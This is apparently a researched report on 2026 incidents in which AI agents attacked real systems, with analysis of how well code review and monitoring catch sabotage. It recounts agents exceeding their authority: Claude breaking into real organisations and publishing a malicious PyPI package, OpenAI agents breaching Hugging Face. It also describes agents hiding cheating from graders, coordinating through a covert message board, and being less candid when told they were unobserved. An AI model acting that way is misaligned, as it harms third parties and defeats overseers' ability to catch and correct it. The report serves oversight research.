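METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the same risk in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access that most outsiders lack, letting it test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and see non-public information about monitoring.

METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months. The finding concerns unauthorised agents in general, and tampering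 with code could be easier or harder than keeping such a group running.

METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and that companies could redact or anonymise non-public details. METR says it also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The report is therefore probably more reliable in the claims it makes than as a complete account of what METR saw.

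In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk was low as of July in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested to METR that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence indicated. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

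In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because if the risk is low because models are not yet capable enough, the conclusion holds only until they are. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in November that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

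Readers outside these organisations can check only part of this. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

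### Does it matter that nobody has found hidden sabotage?

No public evidence shows a model pursuing a secret aim over a long period in real work. The covert cases in the simulations lasted only one task each, and in the run described above, Gemini revealed what it had done when someone asked the right question. People disagree about how reassuring this is.

Anthropic finds it fairly reassuring that it has not seen signs of its models coherently pursuing harmful aims. A model with such an aim would have to hide it in nearly every one of an enormous number of conversations, and a single line of reasoning could reveal it. Anthropic argues that its earlier models could not have hidden such aims reliably, so warning signs would have appeared. Its researchers also deliberately trained misaligned models, and found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce subtle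 or coherent misalignment. Those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model, which Anthropic says significantly limits what they show about newer models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

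Critics reply that Anthropic overlooked those incidents for months. thezvi points out that it noticed the first of them only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI, and asks whether it would notice sabotage. He also doubts that misalignment is safer when it is limited to certain situations, because those could be the situations in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it. He still thinks Anthropic is probably right that today's models lack strong covert abilities, and he accepts "low" as the overall rating. He disagrees mostly about how well the argument will hold up for later models.

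Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide it could not risk being caught and act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months. A clean record would then not be enough to show that the model was aligned. The company considers this scenario very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6.

Much of the dispute depends on how often existing checks would catch sabotage. Suppose someone initially believes there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly sabotaging code. Finding nothing should lower that belief to about 1% if the checks would catch sabotage nine times out of ten, but only to about 8% if they would catch it two times out of ten. Nobody has measured the detection rate for hidden sabotage in everyday work, and it may fall as models improve. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring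 whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught them to do well on alignment tests.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between AI safety researchers and the cybersecurity community. They say the safety researchers mostly treat the year's incidents as a crisis of alignment, and expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. The two communities would probably give a software company overlapping advice, since limiting what an agent's account can do helps against both a misaligned model and a stolen password.

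People who are reassured should change their minds if investigators find one model pursuing the same hidden purpose in several unrelated projects, or a deliberate backdoor in AI-written code that had passed through monitoring months earlier. Good evidence that a model can plan without leaving any trace in its written reasoning should also make them less confident, because many of Anthropic's other claims depend on models being unable to do this.

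Sceptics could reasonably become more confident if outside teams secretly planted realistic sabotage in everyday projects and the normal checks caught nearly all of it. A company could also use its newest models to search code that older models wrote, much as ESET went back through a year of M.E.Doc updates. If repeated searches with better tools kept finding ordinary bugs but no deliberate ones, that would become stronger evidence against hidden sabotage. The evidence would be weaker for code written by the newest model, because there would be no more capable model to check it.

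## What AI agents did to real software systems in 2026

The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened while it was testing how well its models could hack. Anthropic had meant the tests to be simulations, but a mistake in the set-up let Claude attack real organisations and publish a harmful package on PyPI. OpenAI disclosed a larger attack by its own agents in July. Meta later said its models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). More cases became public in September, including some in which the agents had only been looking up information.

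### How Claude came to attack real organisations

Anthropic measures hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a piece of secret text, the "flag". According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but not which systems it was allowed to attack. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the exercises.

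Neither company noticed for months. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It had found three incidents by the next day, and it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not detected anything.

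That search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records, and it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and learned that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real organisation in January. The company then ran the wider search of 481 million transcripts described earlier, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out. That search found no further serious cases, which is reassuring about attacks over the internet. But the first scan would probably not have picked out transcripts in which a model planted a backdoor in code it was supposed to be editing.

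The models came to attack real systems in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with nearly the same name, and attacked it in four runs. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In one run it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule, and it broke into a stranger's system instead. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise running, and the model then broke into someone else's machine.

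### The harmful package on PyPI

Claude Mythos 5 came closest to producing a tampered update. In the fictional company's files, it found instructions for new employees to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to publish a harmful package under that name and wait for the company's machines to install it. Getting an account took most of the run, and at one point the model looked for money to pay for a phone number. It published the package after roughly 1,400 actions.

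Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. Anthropic concluded in its September assessment that all fifteen belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for harmful code. At one company, the scanner doing this check leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's live database.

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. In July Anthropic wrote that it had been available for roughly one hour. The September assessment first said about 90 minutes, but a correction on 10 September changed this to less than an hour. The harmful versions of LiteLLM stayed up more than twice as long. This comparison makes PyPI look slightly better than it should, because LiteLLM was a trusted package with millions of installations a week, while nobody had any reason to install Claude's package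 except to inspect it. Anthropic learned of the upload only from its July search.

### From a fault in the set-up to a fault in the model

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). Its case was reasonable because it had told the models they had no internet access, and because such exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing website would not prove that a target was real.

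By September Anthropic had changed its mind and now described two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The company also said it should not have relied solely on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

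Several experiments with Mythos 5 led to the change. The researchers gave fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of these results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified them as such about 1% of the time.

The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model then remarked that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, the same as before. This result is hard to reconcile with the July diagnosis that an honest mistake caused the attack, because correcting the mistake should have changed the behaviour.

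The mistake still mattered somewhat. When the researchers inserted a line saying outright that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never went ahead with the upload by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model seems to have carried on with very little evidence and stopped only when it was nearly certain. A reminder to stay within the task made it stop 90% of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. These replays start partway through an attack, which may make further misbehaviour more likely, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results.

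Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, but it regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible to complete properly and was rewarded for accepting this. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it. In later simulations of a capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

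The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything, but its own tests give some reason to doubt this. It simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system operations that a model could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. An agent that can't download the time-zone library for the thermostat's clock fix would be in a similar position.

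### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal package store. They used the store to exchange messages and exploited weaknesses in it to reach the internet. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

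| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes and start leaving their own. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a weakness in the store. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have. |
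| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator rights over the store. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and see that the agents are using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' heavy use makes the store unavailable. Responders find the break-in, rebuild the store and report the flaw to the company that makes the software. |
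| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume. Within about a day, agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and download four private collections of source code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it. It does not know whose. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
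| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, tells Hugging Face, and then tells the public. |

Fifty-four days passed between the first sighting in late May and the alert of 19 July. An OpenAI team saw the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June. But when other responders dealt with the break-in of early July, the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They fixed the weakness in the store and let the tests resume, and the agents found another weakness.

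All this happened during a hacking test, where strange network activity is normal, which probably made it easier to dismiss. Hugging Face had no such reason to dismiss what it saw. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, and that the agents had apparently been loose online for days by then.

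Two of the agents' actions came close to tampering with an update, one at the distribution stage and the other at the writing stage. Beginning on 9 July, agents got OpenAI's package store to keep a harmful program under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that later requested the trusted program could have received the harmful one through the normal channel, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. On 13 July, agents changed one of Hugging Face's private collections of source code and submitted the change as a draft proposal, which started the company's automatic checks and ran the agents' code. The change was never merged, released or deployed.

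OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat on the test by getting the answers from Hugging Face, which they guessed might have them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The research model had also learned to get around obstacles in ways that OpenAI had not intended, because training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so.

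Three of the four Claude incidents also began after a model failed to reach or break into its intended target. Letting agents give up may therefore be a simple and useful safeguard. When Anthropic replayed its research model's run with a clear way to end the task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay.

### Cases that began with ordinary tasks

RubyGems is the main package registry for the programming language Ruby. On 11 and 12 May, AI agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it, according to *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). The registry stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Security companies were puzzled because the packages fetched public documents from British local government websites. The agents had apparently been given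 research tasks and were using the registry and a related documentation service to reach the web.

Some packages were more dangerous because they tried to steal users' keys through a flaw in RubyGems that nobody had yet reported. Such keys can let the holder publish new versions of a user's packages. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether any of these attempts succeeded. RubyGems repaired the flaw more than two months later (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*).

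Kitts and colleagues attribute the uploads to OpenAI partly because hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names. This is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can put "oai" in a package name. Willison is more convinced by an earlier incident in which agents took over a German wiki and used similar tricks to fetch similar files. OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. The researchers saw the published packages but not the agents' reasoning, so they can't say why the agents chose this method.

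OpenAI was investigating the report in mid-September (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). Its technical report on Hugging Face describes agents using a Ruby package against its own package store in July, but does not discuss the uploads in May. Kitts and colleagues say that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison thinks OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records or knew and kept quiet, and he considers both bad. In the wiki case, at least some employees had known for weeks, and the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). That makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that OpenAI also kept quiet about RubyGems, but does not prove it.

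In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in Australia got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to the AI Incident Database. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified the government 84 days later. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither side has found evidence that the agent saw anyone's personal records. Albanese criticised OpenAI's response, but Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages also show delays within the government.

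Anthropic found related behaviour in its training records, where the websites and applications were simulated. Some computer tasks had flaws that meant they could not be solved as intended, and models sometimes responded by guessing passwords, resetting other accounts or bypassing logins, on the grounds that none of it was real. In one task, Mythos 5 decided to pay for a ticket with a colleague's card. Such behaviour appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, and Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the tasks. But the company suspects that training in simulations may make its models too quick to assume they are in one, which would be dangerous on a real website.

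### How long it took to notice

| Case | Start (2026) | Discovery | Who discovered it | Time until those affected were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude incidents, including the PyPI package | April at the earliest | 24 July | Anthropic, searching old test records | Up to nearly four months, or three days after discovery; one organisation took longer to reach |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic, gathering transcripts for METR | At least six months |
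| Hugging Face | 11 July | The attack by 16 July, its source on 20 July | Hugging Face found the attack, OpenAI its source | 9 days |
| RubyGems | 5 May | The attack by 12 May, its likely source by 11 September | RubyGems found the attack, outside researchers its likely source | About four months, and not by OpenAI |
| Australian portal | 18 June | By September | OpenAI | 84 days |

The detection delays resemble those in attacks by people. Hugging Face and RubyGems noticed within days because the agents were breaking into Hugging Face's production servers and flooding the RubyGems registry. The quieter Claude cases came out only when Anthropic searched its own records. The affected organisations had little chance of working out that an AI company's test or research task was responsible. Even Hugging Face, which recognised the attacker as an AI agent, needed OpenAI to tell it whose agent it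 was.

The response to Claude's package looks fast or slow depending on what is measured. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, an excellent result for the people who might have installed it. But Anthropic didn't discover until late July that one of its models had attacked a public registry. If the model had kept trying in other runs, quick removals would have limited the damage from each package without anyone at Anthropic noticing the pattern.

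### Were the agents hiding anything?

Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond its assigned task. The incidents involving Claude are therefore not examples of a covert plan. Mythos 5 described each step of its attack in its written reasoning, which anyone who looked could have read.

There is reason for caution about this finding. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might be doing real harm, it admitted the possibility 13% of the time, but this rose to 27% when they described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. Anthropic considers the effect small, but it suggests that the model was somewhat less candid with the people overseeing it.

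The finding also leaves out a case involving the same model. According to Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its tests, and that an agent had created fake online identities. In September, Anthropic had not yet assessed those transcripts. It had built a simulation based on its own incidents and the British one, which tests, among other things, whether a model will try to deceive code reviewers. None of the four Claude incidents involved code reviewers, so the British case may have.

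The OpenAI findings support only half of Anthropic's conclusion. OpenAI's agents also seem to have had no aim beyond their tasks, since nearly everything they did served to find answers or get past an obstacle. But OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to hide cheating from the automatic grader by erasing or altering records of their work. The agents discussed this openly in their reasoning, and none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. There was little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

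Much of the checking in an update pipeline is automatic, and a test suite or an AI code reviewer does much the same job as a grader. An agent that has learned to fool a grader to finish a task could do the same to get a faulty change accepted. People would then receive a hidden defect even though the agent had no wider plan and meant them no harm.

The OpenAI case also weakens one of the safeguards Anthropic counts on, the difficulty of passing plans from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found secret key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights. Nobody had arranged this, but the earlier agents had left the material where later ones would look. Agents could find a backdoor in widely used code the same way.

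## What code review catches and misses

OpenAI's agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code in July, but nobody accepted it. An agent that works on a project legitimately also needs someone to accept its changes. Code review is usually the last time anyone examines the change itself, because later stages mostly check that the right file reaches the right machine.

### A review, step by step

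The programmer or AI agent fixing the thermostat's clock submits the new lines as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the project's main code, and briefly states their purpose, such as "set the clock back correctly when summer time ends". A server builds the program with the new lines and runs the project's automatic tests. One test might set the date to the last Sunday in October and check that the clock goes back.

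The reviewer reads the statement and then the changed lines, to check that they do what the statement says and nothing else. Suppose a fix to a thermostat's clock also lowers the temperature at which the heating turns on to protect pipes from freezing. A careful reviewer would ask why a clock fix needs this, and the author would have to explain it or take it out. Once the reviewer approves, the system merges the lines into the code for the maker's next release.

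If an update to a clock also changed a frost setting, the clock test would still pass, because tests only cover situations that somebody thought of. Whoever writes the update also writes its statement of purpose, so the reviewer has to treat that statement as an unverified claim. The reviewer mainly sees the changed lines, whose effect may depend on code elsewhere in the program.

Teams review code to find faults, keep a consistent style and spread knowledge of the program. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers commented mostly on style, minor improvements and the intentions of the code's author. Another study at Microsoft concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic.

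### How Anthropic reviews code

Anthropic's unusually detailed published accounts of its code review show that the practice is changing quickly. In May 2025 Anthropic required extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that held its models and security systems. Programmers had to sign their changes cryptographically, and specific teams were responsible for the most critical parts. Claude helped review routine changes.

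In April 2026 Anthropic described three layers of checks on code changes. People reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases. These held most of the nontrivial code for developing models and running infrastructure, but only some of the research code. A Claude model also checked proposed changes for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. It should notice, for example, a change to a frost setting in an update described as a clock fix. Automatic tests checked that new infrastructure code did not break security rules. For example, if two machines should not be able to exchange network traffic, a test confirms that they still can't.

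These tests are valuable because they work even if nobody understands the change. The network test fails if any line breaks the rule, whatever reason the author gave. A thermostat maker could likewise test that every new version turns the heating on below 5°C. But people have to choose the rules in advance, and they rarely write down everything a program should never do. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not designed these safeguards specifically against the kinds of sabotage covered in its risk report.

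Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, describes a different division of labour in the undated article *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Claude was writing about 80% of the merged code and human review had become a bottleneck, so the company reserved human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Several AI reviewers, each with a narrow focus, examine every pull request, and people check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. This is hard to reconcile with the April report's statement that people review code before it enters shared codebases. One account may be out of date, or the rule may have had more exceptions than the report suggests.

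According to Clinton, the share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%, and the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website claude.ai. Those bugs were presumably accidental, so the second figure is weak evidence of how well the reviews would catch sabotage. Anthropic's security team runs a much more direct test of its AI reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes, but Clinton does not give the results.

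### How often people find security flaws

Researchers can measure how well reviewers find flaws by giving them code with known flaws. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known flaws. None of the developers found all seven, and more experienced developers did not necessarily do better.

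Those developers knew they were looking for security flaws, which reviewers of a routine update usually don't. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested the more usual situation in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*. They asked 146 people, 105 with at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security at first.

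Each participant reviewed code containing one of two security flaws, both caused by a failure to check user input. One was SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an outsider's text run as a database command. The other let users gain by entering a negative number. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a security flaw and let those who had missed it look again.

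| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Negative number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws have much the same repair, and reviewers could have found either from the code they were shown. They mostly recognised the flaw that had a familiar pattern and missed the one they had to work out for themselves. A harmful change to a thermostat would probably be more like the second, because frost settings are not a standard textbook topic.

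The warning helped, but most participants who had missed the negative number missed it again. Some said they had not been thinking about security the first time, and one said that "in the second review I was actively looking for security flaws". All the code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 participants found, but finding it did not make them significantly more likely to find the security flaw. Looking for mistakes and looking for ways to abuse a program seem to be partly separate skills.

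In a 2022 follow-up by the same research group with 150 participants, asking reviewers from the start to focus on security raised their odds of finding a flaw about eightfold. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference. The request is easy to make, but reviewers may struggle to stay suspicious through hundreds of harmless changes. Many developers also say their employers expect them to check for security problems but don't train them to do it.

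The participants in these experiments were reviewing unfamiliar code with no colleague to ask, so a project's own maintainers might do better. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from two large open-source projects, OpenSSL and PHP, and found that reviewers had raised security concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness, though the comments can't show what reviewers overlooked. Braz and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that review reduces security bugs. Another analysis they cite found that only about 1% of review comments in Google's Chromium project concerned possible security flaws.

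### Reviewing code that AI wrote

None of those experiments involved code written by AI, and AI gives reviewers much more code to read. Monperrus cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. Clinton reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Reviewing eight times as much code at the same pace would take developers at large organisations 80 to 120% of their working hours. They would have to read faster, skip some changes or hand part of the work to machines.

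*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Projects accepted changes by AI agents several times faster than changes by people, and discussed them less. For 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human changes was 21.5%.

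The developer who invoked an agent is a weak check on it, because they wrote its instructions and want the result. It is hard to say whether oversight is getting better or worse. In mid-2025 more than half of the accepted changes by agents had received no human review, but by early 2026 this share had fallen towards the roughly 14% that is normal for human changes. Another study that Agarwal and colleagues cite, however, found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. In Agarwal and colleagues' own data, agents' changes appear to get more independent review than human ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

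To explain such conflicts, the researchers used AI to help analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. They propose that AI can make review better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how the team organises its work. This is plausible, but their sources are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, and they present the theory as one for others to test.

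Reviewers may also be under strain. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took more than five times as long, and the average review time roughly doubled. These teams may have changed in other ways too, so AI may not have caused the whole increase.

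### Should AI reviewers replace people?

AI reviewers can read every change and don't get tired. In a test published in October (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *CyberDual*), three AI reviewers each caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 flaws planted in open-source software, and fewer than 3% of the flaws got past all three. These detection rates are much higher than those in the human experiments, but the code, flaws and instructions differed, so the studies cannot show that AI reviewers are better than people.

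The test also did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a month, one of them harmful, and its AI reviewer catches 90% of harmful changes but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Staff would get about 500 false alarms a month and, in most months, one real alarm. They would soon expect alarms to be false and might approve the harmful change.

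Even a correct warning does not always improve the code. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third corrected it. The reviewers raised legitimate problems, but the average score did not change significantly.

Monperrus argues that people should nevertheless stop reviewing most code, because agents can already do everything review is for, more cheaply and without delays. In this view, people who review AI-written code mostly only appear to check it. They approve it because it looks right and passes the tests, and checking it properly would take too long. Monperrus expects this to get worse as agents write more code. The proposal is to keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel designs and regulated code, and let agents approve the rest, including bug fixes and dependency updates.

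The criticism of human review is largely convincing, and experiments by Braz and colleagues support it. But poor human review does not make AI review good enough to replace it, and Monperrus synthesizes earlier research without running a new test. Monperrus also raises two serious objections. A person who is unsure about a change will typically say so, while a model may silently approve it. A model may also miss the kinds of flaw it tends to write. Monperrus's main remedies are to require agreement between several different AI reviewers and to train them to flag uncertainty.

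These remedies mainly address honest mistakes, and sabotage raises further problems. An AI reviewer may have its own reasons to give a wrong verdict, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in one of the simulations described earlier. Dependency updates can also be risky, since many users received the harmful versions of LiteLLM that way. Clinton and Monperrus sensibly want to save people's attention for critical changes, but someone first has to decide which changes are critical, and a clock fix would not normally be among them.

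If a reviewer, human or AI, notices that the thermostat's frost setting is wrong, the author will probably correct it and everyone will move on. The customers are safe, but nobody has asked whether the error was deliberate. An agent that regularly tried to insert harmful changes could then look like one that made a lot of mistakes. A company could check for this by recording the flaws that reviewers find and looking for authors, human or AI, whose mistakes keep having similar effects.

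### The arithmetic of combining reviewers

Adding a second reviewer can catch more harmful changes, but it helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. The chance that both miss a harmful change is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it given that the first did.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of harmful changes. Out of 1,000, the first misses 100. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, the second misses ten of those, so 1% of the total get through. But the changes the first reviewer missed may be unusually hard to spot. If the second catches only two thirds of them, about 33 get through, or 3.3%. The second reviewer is still well worth having, but more than three times as many harmful changes get through as would if the errors were independent.

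Two thirds is a realistic figure, because in the test by Yang and colleagues a reviewer from another company caught roughly that share of the flaws a Claude reviewer missed. If the errors of all three reviewers had been independent, only one or two of the 1,088 flaws should have got past all of them, but 28 did, so some flaws were evidently hard for every model. The test involved no human reviewers, so it can't show whether a person would have caught those 28.

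The difference grows if someone can keep trying. With a 1% chance of success each time, they would need 69 attempts for an even chance of getting at least one harmful change through. With a 3.3% chance, they would need about 21. These figures assume that a failed attempt has no consequences. A human programmer caught planting a backdoor would lose access to the project, but a company that treats each rejected change as an ordinary error may give the same AI model its next task.

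Reviewers may also become less careful when they know another reviewer is checking the same change. A person might approve a change after a quick look because an AI reviewer has already passed it, and an AI reviewer might leave doubtful points to the person who makes the final decision.

This effect could cancel out the benefit of a second reviewer. For example, a reviewer who misses 10% of harmful changes when working alone might miss 30% when relying on a second reviewer. If the second reviewer still caught two thirds of those, the pair would miss 10%, the same as the first reviewer working alone.

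### What no checker can decide in general

No program can examine every possible update and always answer correctly whether it would ever do harm. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Under Rice's theorem, if a question about what a program does has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no general procedure can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, which can still be easy to answer.

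In the thermostat example, no checker can tell for every program whether it will turn off the heating. Given any program that has nothing to do with heating, someone could write a new program that runs the old one and then, if it ever finishes, turns off the heating. The new program turns off the heating if and only if the old one finishes, so a perfect heating checker could also tell whether any program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

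People can still prove that a particular program is correct, even though the theorem rules out a method that always gives the right answer for every program. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification says. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods. AI systems are becoming better at writing such proofs, so they should take less work in the future. A company can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and reject any update the checker cannot verify.

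A proof can rule out hidden behaviour that would break the specification, which ordinary testing cannot do. But it covers only what the specification states. If the thermostat's specification requires the clock to be right but doesn't mention frost, the maker could prove that the software meets it and the pipes could still freeze. Someone who wanted to cause harm might attack the specification instead of the code, so people or AI systems would have to review the specification too.

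### Changes that never reach a reviewer

On 14 May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users on the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever made it had circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes.

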